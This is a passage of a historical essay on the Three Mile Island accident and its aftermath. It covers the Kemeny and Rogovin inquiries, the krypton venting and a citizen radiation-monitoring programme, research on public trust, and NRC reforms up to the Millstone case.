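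New requirements often were not applied to older plants either. The Commission found little systematic consideration of backfitting, or applying new safety requirements to already licensed plants. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, had told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency planning on operating plants because it had to balance cost against safety. The committee found that the cost would not have been significant. Pigford replied that the NRC had begun reviewing older plants more than three years earlier and that some utilities had modified their reactors as a result, though he conceded that work on emergency plans had been somewhat slow.

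The Commission's evidence about inspections was especially damaging. Shortly before the accident, the principal inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already reported in 1978 that inspectors at construction sites did little independent testing and relied heavily on the utilities' evaluations. The NRC also depended on utilities to report unusual events, even though reporting a problem might bring a company expensive new rules.

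Pigford pointed out that independent testing of all construction work would have taken enormous resources. He thought careful auditing of the industry's tests was the only practical method, and noted that the NRC had already stationed full-time inspectors at some plants. This is a good argument against retesting everything, but it does not excuse an inspection in which nobody looked at the equipment.

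Penalties did little to make up for weak inspection. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that the NRC proposed to fine the utility $155,000 for violations at Three Mile Island, the most the law allowed. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. It also cited a GAO finding that the NRC had sometimes reduced fines to spare companies financial hardship.

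The most serious accusation was that the NRC had kept some of the Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents, but industry opposition delayed them. The Kemeny Commission still said only that the NRC had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". That is milder than the charge of regulatory capture that Japan's parliamentary inquiry made in 2012.

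Pigford rejected even the milder charge. He argued that weighing costs against safety does not prove a wish to promote the industry, and that investigators can examine decisions but not attitudes. He also complained that, with one narrow exception, the Commission's staff had questioned nobody from the parts of the industry that had no role in the accident. The Commission had good evidence that some NRC decisions favoured the industry, but much weaker evidence about the motives behind them.

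### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell while the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators apparently trusted the level and interfered with the emergency water supply, the same mistake that later damaged the core at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse core was not damaged because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes.

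Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his company about an earlier reactor incident in an internal memorandum. If the reactor had been at full power, he wrote, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its covering of water, possibly damaging the fuel. He strongly urged the company to give operators clear instructions about when to leave the emergency cooling on. The company sent its customers no new instructions, and the Commission concluded that acting on the warning could have prevented the accident.

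In January 1978 an NRC official also pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not tell the utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, analysed how operators might respond to a rising level and falling pressure. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to reply, and never passed his concern on to its customers. The NRC and its expert panel also received the analysis, with no better result.

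An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to consider what the Davis-Besse operators had done. He finally went directly to the commissioners, as NRC policy allowed. Two commissioners thought the matter serious enough to pursue, but they did not meet him until a week before the accident.

The NRC did publish a description of the Davis-Besse incident under the heading "valve malfunction", but it did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency water. A utility could therefore have read it carefully without learning the main lesson. At Three Mile Island, reports from other plants sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on them. A relief valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island about a year before the accident, and the utility responded by installing the indicator light that later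 misled its operators.

These warnings are easier to see in hindsight. The Commission did not say how many other concerns the NRC's staff were handling at the time, and no agency can treat every memorandum as urgent. But four people in three organisations had warned about the same specific mistake. The GAO had also criticised the NRC in 1978, before the accident, for having no systematic way to find danger signs in its reports from plants. Kemeny told Congress that the accident would have been a minor incident if anyone had followed through on any one of several matters.

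### A single administrator and a disputed halt

The Commission wanted the president to appoint the NRC's new administrator, with the Senate's consent, and to be able to dismiss that person. One member told Time that a group delays decisions while it searches for "the lowest common denominator of agreement". The Commission also proposed a committee of up to 15 people to watch over the agency and the industry. The committee would include at least one state governor and members of the public, and would report to the president and Congress at least once a year. Kemeny called the two proposals a package deal, and another member, Theodore Taylor, said he would have serious doubts about a single administrator without the committee.

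Some legislators thought five commissioners were safer than a single administrator because they represented a range of opinions. Representative Jonathan Bingham worried that policy might swing sharply whenever a new president replaced the administrator. Kemeny answered that voters should decide the future of nuclear power through national elections, and that an organisation as large as the NRC needed strong daily management.

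The Commission also recommended that the NRC set deadlines for resolving generic problems and adopt safety improvements unless their costs clearly outweighed the benefits. The outside expert panel would gain the right to raise any safety issue in licensing and receive a formal reply. A state would need an emergency plan approved by the Federal Emergency Management Agency before a new plant in its territory could operate.

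The Commission's members could not agree on whether to halt construction permits temporarily. Eight of the 12 voted for at least one version, but no version won the seven votes its rules required. One version, which would have lasted until the president and Congress had considered the Commission's recommendations, received six votes, with four against and two abstentions. Another, which would have lasted until the NRC adopted rules that kept new plants away from large populations, also received six. Kemeny supported the first but opposed the second because the existing NRC could have ended that halt simply by announcing a new policy.

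Representative Edward Markey, who had proposed a halt in the House, told the U.S. Congress hearing that the report lacked the courage of its convictions. He compared it to repairing a defective car while it was still moving. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made much the same criticism in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*. He argued that a Commission demanding fundamental changes should have asked for a halt until they were in place, and he blamed Kemeny for not negotiating a compromise among the members who wanted a halt.

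Taylor replied at the hearing that the Commission had in effect recommended a halt. It had unanimously advised the NRC to issue no new construction permit or operating licence until it had considered the new safety improvements, checked the utility's competence and approved the local emergency plans. Harry McPherson, another member, said that some absent colleagues did not think they had voted for a moratorium, since the NRC would decide each case separately. Patrick Haggerty, who drafted the recommendation, opposed a general halt because the Commission had studied only a few companies. His objection fits the limits that the Commission itself listed. But Markey and Nader had found an inconsistency, since the recommendation left these decisions to an agency that the Commission considered unable to do its job.

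Nader also accused the Commission of ignoring citizens' access to the NRC's decisions. This was only partly fair, because the Commission had recommended that the agency give interested people a meaningful chance to take part in rulemaking and to challenge its technical evidence. But it did not propose the public money for citizens who contested licences or the legal protection for whistleblowers that Nader wanted. The lack of whistleblower protection is surprising, given how much of the Commission's evidence came from insiders whose superiors had failed to act on their warnings.

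Other members criticised the inquiry in separate statements. Russell Peterson of the Audubon Society wrote that no highly qualified technical critic of nuclear safety had tested the Commission's work, and that some members and staff shared the complacency they had criticised in the NRC. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona, wanted the Commission to say which companies were fit to run reactors. Trunk wanted a fixed period of about two years for carrying out the recommendations rather than an open-ended halt, and thought the Commission had been too kind to the press.

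These disagreements make it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one faction. At the hearing, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power praised the investigation, and much of their argument was about what should follow from it. Their reaction shows that politicians found the inquiry credible, but it is weak evidence of whether the wider public did.

### Carter keeps the five commissioners

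Carter (1979), in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*, delivered on 7 December, acknowledged the serious failings that the Commission had found in government and industry. He also said that the country could not abandon nuclear power or accept a lengthy moratorium, because one plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day. The NRC had already decided not to license new plants until it settled on better safety criteria, so a temporary pause existed even without the Commission's recommendation.

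Carter replaced the NRC's chairman but kept its five-member structure. According to Bowdoin College's *President Carter's Measured Response*, a history written for a course, the NRC had resisted abolition but accepted most of the other recommendations as necessary and feasible. In March 1980 Carter sent Congress a reorganisation plan, explaining in the accompanying *Message of the President* that the chairman would direct the agency's daily work and take charge in a nuclear emergency. Under *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the commissioners would still make policy and rules and decide cases.

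In May Carter amended the plan to give the commissioners more say in choosing senior officials. Carter (1980) said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* that he wanted stronger management while "preserving the advantages of the Commission form". The amended plan addressed the confusion over who was in charge during the accident and kept the range of opinion that Bingham had defended. But it did not guarantee the new leadership from outside that the Kemeny Commission considered essential to changing attitudes. According to Bowdoin College, Kemeny nevertheless called Carter's proposals "completely responsive" to his commission's aims.

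### The Rogovin report and the warning about public confidence

The NRC paid for its own inquiry into the accident and, because of the conflict of interest, chose an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead it. *NRC Special Inquiry on TMI (Rogovin Report)* (Rogovin, 1980) examined the technical causes and how the NRC's regulatory processes had worked. It concluded, much as Kemeny had, that such an accident could happen again without basic changes in the industry and its regulation. GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History* compared the investigations and judged them generally consistent, though they differed in depth. It noted that earlier GAO reports had identified many of the same problems.

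The agreement is significant because the NRC had an interest in a gentler verdict from the inquiry it funded. In *TMI Lessons*, Jack Devanney describes both inquiries as products of the establishment that were reluctant to hold anyone accountable, though he considers their reports factual and apparently honest. His main objection is that they treated an accident with no detectable radiation harm as proof that nuclear power was unacceptably unsafe. The Kemeny Commission made the narrower argument that the accident was intolerable whatever its health effects, because the operators no longer understood the reactor's condition and could not be certain of preventing a major release.

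The Commission also warned that unless parts of the industry and the NRC changed fundamentally, they would eventually "totally destroy public confidence" and with it nuclear power as a usable energy source. Nobody can test this prediction directly, because the industry and the regulator both changed after 1979. Surveys from those years support only part of it, since distrust of the authorities persisted near the plant while national support for nuclear power barely moved. But residents who wanted reactors to keep running also wanted better safeguards, so their support may have depended on the kind of reform the Commission had demanded.

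## Whom residents believed during the cleanup, and experiments on trust, 1980 to 1993

A poll in April 1979 found that 69 percent of residents near Three Mile Island approved of how the government had managed the accident, but another poll the following March found that only 32 percent did. Walker, who reports both results, attributes the fall partly to the Kemeny and Rogovin reports and to the well-publicised transcripts of the NRC commissioners' meetings during the crisis. He also mentions fear of radiation and uncertainty about the plant's future. If he is right, the NRC lost approval partly because people learned more about how it had behaved.

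The figure of 69 percent seems to conflict with the strong distrust of officials and utilities that Dohrenwend and colleagues found in the same month, but the survey questions were different. A resident could approve of how the government had handled the emergency, including the governor's part in it, and still doubt what federal officials said about radiation.

Many residents also believed that the early reports had deliberately misled them. The Kemeny Commission found no organised cover-up, and Rogovin found no direct evidence that the utility had wilfully withheld critical information from the NRC. But some people who knew the evidence were also suspicious of the company. Henry Myers, the science adviser to a House committee, concluded that it had withheld significant information about how serious the accident was, and Rogovin's answer to him did not satisfy two of the NRC's five commissioners.

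### The plan to release the krypton

After the accident, the containment building held a large amount of krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.7 years. Workers could not spend long inside while the gas remained, and it might leak out. The NRC's staff considered several ways to remove it and preferred to release it gradually into the air. They expected this to expose people to much less radiation than a year of normal operation at a nuclear plant. Metropolitan Edison had proposed the same method, which would be quicker than installing equipment to capture the gas.

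Robert Gary had already petitioned the NRC in February 1980 to capture the krypton with cooling traps and to set up a radiation monitoring programme. Harold Denton's office denied both petitions, according to an NRC letter about a constituent's complaint.

On 19 March NRC staff held a public meeting about the krypton in a fire hall in Middletown. About 500 people filled the hall, and some who could not get in banged on the doors and windows. One person told the officials, "I want to believe you, but I don't." Some audience members called them liars and murderers. The next evening, at a meeting in Elizabethtown, police restrained a schoolteacher who tried to rush the stage. Most residents disapproved of this behaviour, but Walker thinks many of them shared the concerns behind it.

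The TMI Legal Fund, a group opposed to the release, sent the NRC a detailed objection, *Comment to NUREG-0662* (Molholt, 1980), on 14 April. Molholt agreed that the krypton would have to be removed eventually but denied that removal was urgent, since workers could already enter the building with protective clothing and their own air supply. By his figures, krypton accounted for 0.8 of the 2.0 rems of penetrating radiation a worker would receive in an hour, so removing it would lengthen a worker's permitted stay only from 1.5 hours to 2.5. He wanted the NRC to install a system for capturing the gas while workers inspected the building.

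Molholt argued that no dose of radiation is completely safe, while Denton told reporters that the health risks of the release were "trivial". Both could have been right, because a very small dose may carry a very small risk. They disagreed mainly about whether residents should accept any avoidable risk to speed up the cleanup.

Molholt's stronger argument was that the NRC's staff relied largely, and perhaps entirely, on information from the utility, which had a financial interest in the cheapest method. He added that the NRC had not published enough data for the public to evaluate its conclusions, and that this made the right to comment meaningless. He asked for an independent assessment.

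### A second opinion from the regulator's critics

Governor Thornburgh sought advice from both sides. On 27 March he held a press conference with Denton and introduced him as "a source of reliable information" who had served him well. The next day he met two members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a prominent critic of nuclear safety, and asked the group to study the proposed release.

Henry Kendall, the group's chairman, accepted on 4 April. His letter, now in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the review team, which included the group's Daniel Ford and two reactor experts from a California consulting firm. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, would review the work. Denton promised to cooperate with the team. Thornburgh then asked the NRC to extend its public comment period, due to end on 17 April, and to postpone its decision until the study was ready.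 He told the agency that he was undecided about the release and hoped for a broad consensus.

The team reported within about a month. It agreed that the krypton had to be removed, and it examined four methods, including release into the air. It concluded that none would present a serious radiation hazard to the public, but it expected the release to cause people additional stress. NRC's *Final Environmental Assessment for Decontamination of the Three Mile Island Unit 2* records that Kendall's group advised against the existing plan, and that he emphasised this was "primarily because of the stress problem".

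The critics' experts had every reason to look for a physical danger but had not found a serious one, so the main remaining question was how much weight to give to people's fear. The NRC kept to its plan, and Thornburgh supported it after the review satisfied him that the release would not threaten public health. The NRC also used its critics' credibility when it replied to someone who had objected to the release, citing their conclusion that it would have no direct physical effects on health.

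Walker writes that the governor's actions "seemed to take the edge off" residents' concerns, but this is a historian's impression rather than a measurement. At the same time, residents were preparing to check the release themselves.

### Residents measure the radiation

Local officials had wanted their own radiation readings since the summer of 1979. Lancaster County, less than two miles from the plant, looked into buying a monitoring system but gave up when it learned it would cost more than $100,000. The mayor of Middletown wrote to President Carter asking for monitoring by an agency with no existing role at Three Mile Island. In early 1980 the Department of Energy brought together seven organisations to plan a programme that residents would run.

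*The Citizen Radiation Monitoring Program for the TMI Area* (Baratta, Gricar and Jester, 1981) describes a programme sponsored by the state's environmental department, Pennsylvania State University and the Department of Energy. The sponsors invited all 12 municipalities within about five miles of the plant to take part, and all agreed. Some local officials doubted that ordinary citizens could take accurate readings, and worried that conflicting figures would add to the confusion.

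Officials in each municipality nominated about four residents, 51 in all. The nominees included teachers, secretaries, police officers, engineers, housewives, retired people and a postal carrier. Forty-eight had finished high school, and about half had taken a course in chemistry or physics. Eleven already had some training in radiation monitoring.

The residents took a 36-hour course in 11 sessions over three weeks in April. They studied radioactivity, its effects on the body, the statistics of counting radiation and the accident itself. They also practised with the instruments, including for a day at the university's research reactor. Forty people sat the final examination and 36 passed, and the organisers arranged another sitting for the rest. Four percent of the participants dropped out.

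The instructors avoided giving opinions about nuclear power, scheduled the most controversial subjects late in the course and left half an hour each evening for informal conversation. But when they compared the risk of radiation with other risks, participants became uneasy and started to question other parts of the course. The instructors returned to the subject in a later session, but Baratta and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some credibility.

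The organisers disagreed about which instrument to use, so university researchers tested a dozen against krypton, most of them in a plastic-walled room. Ionisation chambers mainly register penetrating gamma rays, but krypton-85 emits mostly beta particles, which travel only a short distance. The chambers failed to detect the gas even at 22 times the concentration that federal rules allowed in public areas. A Geiger counter with a thin window could detect it at about a third of the permitted concentration. Residents with only an ionisation chamber could therefore have taken honest, accurate readings and missed the krypton.

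Each municipality received a Geiger counter and an ionisation chamber. If the Geiger counter's reading rose above normal and the ionisation chamber's did not, krypton had probably reached the station. Paper charts recorded the readings continuously. At about 6 p.m. every day a resident wrote down the highest, lowest and average levels in a report and posted a copy at the station. Anyone could also look at the instruments there at any hour. The next morning a driver took the charts to the state's environmental department. Its staff checked them, corrected mistakes, and sent a summary of the readings from all 12 stations to the municipalities, the press and government agencies.

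Formal publication began on 23 May, five weeks before the release, so the residents had time to learn the normal levels and find the faults in the system. Over 42 days, the 12 stations lost 53 days of reports to equipment failures and 29 to residents' failure to take or submit readings. The ionisation chambers were about 12 years old, came from a desert test site and malfunctioned in wet weather. The residents made only 32 errors, mostly minor misreadings.

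### What the evaluation found about credibility

On the first and last days of the course, the organisers asked participants to rate how much they trusted information from 11 organisations, on a scale from 1 (completely) to 5 (never). The table gives the average scores for eight of the organisations.

| Source of information | Start of course | End of course |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University | 2.0 | 1.8 |
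| Township officials | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| State environmental department | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Department of Energy | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Governor's office | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| NRC | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Metropolitan Edison | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Only the Environmental Protection Agency's score improved by a statistically significant amount. Baratta and colleagues suggest this was because the agency supplied and maintained some of the instruments, which made its work more visible to participants. The NRC's score did not improve, even though its critics and its own inquiry had blamed much of the public's fear on poor understanding of radiation, and these residents now understood radiation much better. The university had the best score before teaching began, so the course cannot have created its good reputation.

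Participants felt better able to judge their own safety. Their average agreement that they had enough information to do so rose from 2.9 to 3.4, on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. They also became less likely to think that local radiation was above safe levels. But their views on releasing the krypton and reopening the undamaged reactor did not change significantly. On average, they disagreed with the statement "I have been brainwashed in this course".

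The organisers conducted these surveys among people who took the course, before the krypton was released. For the wider public's reaction, Baratta and colleagues relied on interviews with the monitors and with local and state officials. The mayor of Middletown called the programme one of the most significant efforts to reduce tension during the release. However, some news organisations did not publish the readings because they were already getting figures from the utility and government agencies.

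The programme was also less independent than its name suggested. The state reviewed the readings before distributing the summaries and kept the original charts. The NRC and Metropolitan Edison had attended the planning meetings. Three Penn State staff wrote the evaluation, which appeared in a series that carried the names of the NRC and the utility's parent company. Residents could still check the state's summary against the figures posted at their local station, without relying on any of these organisations. People in Japan also took their own measurements after the Fukushima accident.

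### The release and the quiet response

From 28 June to 12 July 1980, the utility released about 44,000 curies of krypton. EPA's *Environmental radioactivity at the TMI (Three Mile Island), venting phase* calculated a maximum dose of 0.86 millirem to the skin and 0.0071 millirem to the whole body. The skin dose is higher because beta particles hardly penetrate the body. Before the release, the residents' own instruments had recorded average background gamma radiation of about 0.007 to 0.016 millirem per hour. The largest whole-body dose from the krypton therefore equaled an hour or less of normal background radiation.

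The residents detected krypton at 10 of their 12 stations. The highest total, 0.105 millirem to the skin, came from Londonderry, a mile northeast of the plant. This was about an eighth of the maximum that EPA calculated. The two figures are compatible because the residents' figure describes a fixed station, while EPA's is the highest exposure the agency could infer from its measurements. Baratta and colleagues found the residents' results generally consistent with those of other organisations. Finding krypton probably helped the programme, because readings of zero from old instruments would have been less convincing.

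A trade journal quoted by Walker described the local mood during the release as "stoical resolve", with some anxiety and irritation. In March, people had been shouting at the NRC. It is impossible to say how much any one measure contributed to the change, because the critics' review, the governor's support and the residents' monitoring all came within three months. Every municipality within about five miles took part in the monitoring, which left no similar place nearby for comparison. People may also have calmed down because the decision was final, or because the first days of the release passed without incident.

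The low doses resolved the question of physical harm, but the legal dispute over whether the NRC had been entitled to approve the krypton release continued. In November 1980 a federal appeals court ruled that the release had been illegal, according to *tmi chronology*, published by TMI-Alert, a local group that opposed the plant. *TMI-2*, a later history by the same group, still describes the krypton as "illegally vented".

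Lancaster, which drew its drinking water from the river beside the plant, had more success in court. The city sued the NRC in 1979 to stop the discharge of contaminated water, and in February 1980 it won a settlement that effectively prohibited releasing water from the accident into the river. The utility eventually evaporated more than two million gallons of treated water instead. Residents did not have to trust assurances about the river as long as the agreement could be enforced.

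### Restarting the undamaged reactor

The first reactor at Three Mile Island was shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC ordered it to stay shut down. Its owner needed the income and asked for permission to restart it within weeks. The NRC's hearings began in October 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists contested the reactor's design, while local groups and residents challenged the emergency plans and the company's finances and management.

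One group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that the NRC also had to consider how the restart would affect residents' mental health. The agency replied that the law gave it no basis for doing so and that mental health experts should deal with such questions. In January 1982 an appeals court ordered the NRC to assess the psychological effects, but the Supreme Court overturned the order in April 1983.

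Each side had a reasonable argument. The Kemeny Commission had found that mental stress was the accident's main health effect, so regulators who left it out would be ignoring the best-documented harm. But if they had to count fear as a harm, public distrust could block a physically safe plant, and opponents would have a reason to keep people frightened.

The company's conduct then strengthened its opponents' arguments. In 1981 an NRC office reported that two shift supervisors at the undamaged reactor had cheated on their licensing examinations, and the company found more cheating that dated back to August 1979. In 1983 a grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison for giving false information about leak tests at the damaged reactor before the accident. The company pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others, so residents who had doubted its honesty could now point to a criminal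 conviction. An emergency drill in November 1983 also revealed major deficiencies at the company that now ran the plant.

Meanwhile, official assessments of the damage grew more serious. A few days after the accident, the NRC had estimated that 2 to 15 percent of the core was damaged and that melting was "insignificant" at worst. In the summer of 1982, engineers lowered a small camera into the core and found a large empty space above a pile of rubble. A company spokesman pointed out that broken fuel was not the same as melted fuel. In February 1985, investigators found strong evidence that some fuel had melted, and by 1988 they estimated that about half the core had melted.

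These discoveries were partly reassuring because, although half the core had melted, very little of the most dangerous radioactive material had escaped and the steel vessel had held. In 1993 researchers concluded that the vessel was stronger than experts had believed, although they could not tell how close it had come to failing. The early statements about radiation reaching the public proved far more accurate than those about the reactor. A resident who judged the radiation figures by the mistakes about the core would have been too suspicious, but had no easy way to know that.

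In August 1984 the NRC's staff reported that the company had replaced the executives mainly responsible for its failures. Thornburgh asked the NRC to wait until it had fully investigated the remaining doubts about management. On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart. James Asselstine, who voted against it, doubted that the company had the necessary integrity and competence. The reactor returned to service in October, after the Supreme Court declined to extend the orders delaying it.

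Only about 50 people demonstrated against the restart, a tenth of the crowd in the Middletown fire hall five years earlier. By then Thornburgh was urging people to accept the court's decision. The small turnout could mean that opponents had come to trust the company, had lost interest or had given up.

### Slovic's study of how trust changes

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that conflicts over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. He rejected the idea that they come from public ignorance or irrationality. Officials at Three Mile Island, by contrast, often blamed public distrust on ignorance about radiation. Participants in the monitoring course learned the science without coming to trust the NRC more, which gives Slovic's argument some support.

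Slovic also studied how news affects trust, in a survey he later deposited in a data archive as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). He gave people 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear plant and asked how much each would increase or decrease their trust in the plant's management. They rated each event as though it were the only one, which isolated the effect of a single piece of news. Nobody could do this in Middletown in 1980, when several things were happening at once.

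The best-known claim from this research is that trust is easier to lose than to gain. People might react this way because bad news is more vivid, but sound reasoning could also lead them to the same result. In a hypothetical example, a careless operator has a serious incident in 10 percent of years and a careful one in 1 percent. An incident would then multiply the odds that the operator is careless by 10. A year without an incident would divide those odds by only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so it would take about 24 such years to cancel out one incident.

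By the same arithmetic, some good news should count for much more than a quiet year. A careless operator can easily have a quiet year, but is less likely to invite hostile experts to examine its plans or let residents run their own instruments. Later experiments found that people's reactions also depend on the kind of news and on what they already think of the organisation, so bad news does not always weigh more. For example, people who already trust a regulator may excuse a mistake that confirms other people's suspicions.

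Slovic's comparison of good and bad news depends on which events the researcher chooses, and there is no obvious way to pair a good event with an equally important bad one. People may also misjudge how they would react to imaginary news. Approval near Three Mile Island fell from 69 to 32 percent between two polls, which shows how quickly real opinion can change but not how long it would have taken to recover.

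Research has also found that people tend to trust those who seem to share their values. This could explain why the monitors rated township officials above the NRC, and why a critic's reassurance about krypton might be more convincing than the regulator's. But the township officials had also nominated the monitors, and the university that scored best had technical expertise as well as some independence from the company. Evaluators did not ask participants why they trusted one source more than another. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same radiation reading and varying only who reported it.

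## Reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980 to 2010

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stationed inspectors at every operating plant, widened evacuation plans and eventually published a colour-coded rating of each reactor. By most measures, American plants became safer. But in the 1990s the agency discovered that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had departed from its approved design for years. In 2002 workers found a deep hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant whose public ratings had all been green.

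### The action plan

In 1980 the NRC published an action plan that turned the inquiries' recommendations into tasks for the agency and the industry. Owners had to install instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, which the indicator light at Three Mile Island had not done. Evacuation plans had to cover about ten miles around each plant, up from the two miles the NRC had accepted at Three Mile Island. Plans also had to address contaminated food and water in a second zone of about 50 miles.

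The agency also created an office to analyse operating experience, as congressional auditors had advised in 1978. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the office's staff collected reports from plants, looked for patterns and sent the lessons back to the industry. Such an office might have spread the warning from Davis-Besse in 1977, when operators made the same mistake that later damaged the core at Three Mile Island. In 1999 the NRC abolished the office to improve efficiency and divided its duties among other offices.

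Employees who disagreed with a decision also gained a formal procedure for submitting a written "differing professional opinion," which managers had to review and answer. The procedure did not guarantee that staff felt free to object. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the advocacy group POGO, cites a 1993 report in which inspectors told the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, that they had been pressured not to find violations. *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, by Public Citizen, another group critical of the NRC, cites a 2002 survey in which only 53 percent of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up in the agency.

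### Inspectors who live near the plant

The Atomic Energy Commission tried out resident inspectors in 1974, and the NRC began a regular programme in 1978. Its action plan called for resident inspectors at every operating site and at construction sites where a reactor was at least 15 percent complete. The residents inspect the plant, respond first when something goes wrong and track its daily condition. Specialists from regional offices handle subjects such as fire protection and engineering design.

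In 1980 Congress worried that a resident inspector might know too little about a complex plant, or become too friendly with the people who ran it. According to *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), the NRC responded by setting qualification requirements, limiting the length of each posting, tightening the code of conduct and keeping supervisors in frequent contact with inspectors. It also required at least two inspectors at every operating site, so that each had a knowledgeable colleague who did not work for the plant's owner.

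From 1988, the NRC assigned each site one more inspector than it had reactors, so a site with two reactors had three inspectors. In 1999, its staff proposed ending this rule at 34 sites with more than one reactor, because safety had improved and they wanted to send inspectors where the problems were. Every site would still have at least two inspectors.

The limit on postings gives inspectors less time to grow close to a plant's managers, but also less time to learn the plant. NRC (1997) credited a five-year limit with helping to keep inspectors objective, but the agency was already planning to try seven years, which later became the rule (NRC, 2022). The agency also discourages inspectors from social activities involving plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with those employees. Plant owners pay fees that cover the inspectors' working time, but the NRC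 employs the inspectors and decides where they work. According to Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, Ho Nieh, who became chairman that year, is the first former resident inspector to lead the agency.

### The industry's confidential inspections

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams visit plants, evaluate how well the utilities run them and give the results to the utilities' executives. The institute keeps these evaluations confidential.

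Supporters of confidentiality argue that workers and managers will describe their mistakes more openly if their words are unlikely to reach newspapers or courts. Executives may also accept blunt criticism from their peers more readily in private. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute criticised a plant or whether its owner acted on the criticism, so the public may have no reason to trust a plant more even if the evaluations have made it safer.

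GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) made one of the institute's criticisms public. After marsh grass clogged the water intakes at the Salem plant in New Jersey in April 1994 and led to a reactor shutdown, the institute had blamed the plant's management. In its own inspection reports at that time, the NRC deliberately avoided commenting on managers' competence, which it considered the owner's responsibility. The industry's inspectors could therefore address a cause of accidents that the NRC's reports omitted. But their private criticism did not keep Salem running, and its owner shut down both reactors in 1995 after years of equipment failures.

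### Safety goals without a definition of a safe plant

In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, or to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal allowed an extra annual risk of one in two million. The NRC also came to use a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. At that rate, the 104 reactors licensed to operate in 2004 would have one core-damage accident every 96 years on average.

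The NRC used the goals to judge its regulations, but no plant had to prove that it met them. Instead, the agency presumed that a plant was safe if it matched its approved design and followed the rules. Several current and former inspectors told GAO that they could not easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one. The presumption also relied on checks that plants still matched their designs, and the NRC had stopped most of those inspections.

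### Millstone and the worker's complaint

When Millstone's oldest reactor shut down for refuelling, workers moved its used fuel into a pool of water. The safety analysis behind its licence assumed that they would normally move only part of the core, after letting the fuel cool for a set time. George Galatis, an engineer, realised that they routinely moved the whole core, and sometimes too soon. He and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC in 1995. According to NRC (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years.

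NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant that November, but would not discuss the company's past conduct while investigations continued. The inspector general then found that regional staff had known about the refuelling practice but said they had not realised it conflicted with the safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to check. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, told Senator Joseph Lieberman that the inquiry had found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company. The acting inspector general agreed to present his findings at a public meeting in nearby New London, which Jackson called an unusual step.

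The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually concluded that the company had shown "careless disregard" for the rules, but that the refuelling violations had no safety significance because enough margin had always remained. More importantly, Galatis's complaint led to further inspections, which showed that Millstone had operated outside its approved design for years. The NRC could no longer be confident that other plants matched their approved designs, so it required the owners of all 110 licensed reactors to certify that their plants did.

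In 1993, workers at Millstone tried about 30 times over 74 days to stop a leak in a high-pressure steam line without shutting down the reactor, and eventually made it worse. The NRC's senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, according to another inspector who spoke to GAO, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no legal basis for one. The resident inspector had evidently kept his independence.

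The NRC also kept accepting the company's promises. Its senior managers first discussed Millstone as a problem plant in 1991 but did not put it on their "Watch List" of poor performers until January 1996. The inspector general found that new improvement plans and management changes had "lulled" the staff into waiting. The NRC had no precise criteria for the list. A consulting firm it hired identified ten plants that were not on the list but had safety indicators similar to those of plants that were.

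In December 1997 the NRC proposed penalties of $2.1 million against Millstone's owner (*Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties*, 1997). That was about what a week's shutdown of one reactor would cost the company, based on the NRC's estimate for an idle plant. Keeping Millstone closed until the company fixed its problems put far more pressure on the company than the fine did.

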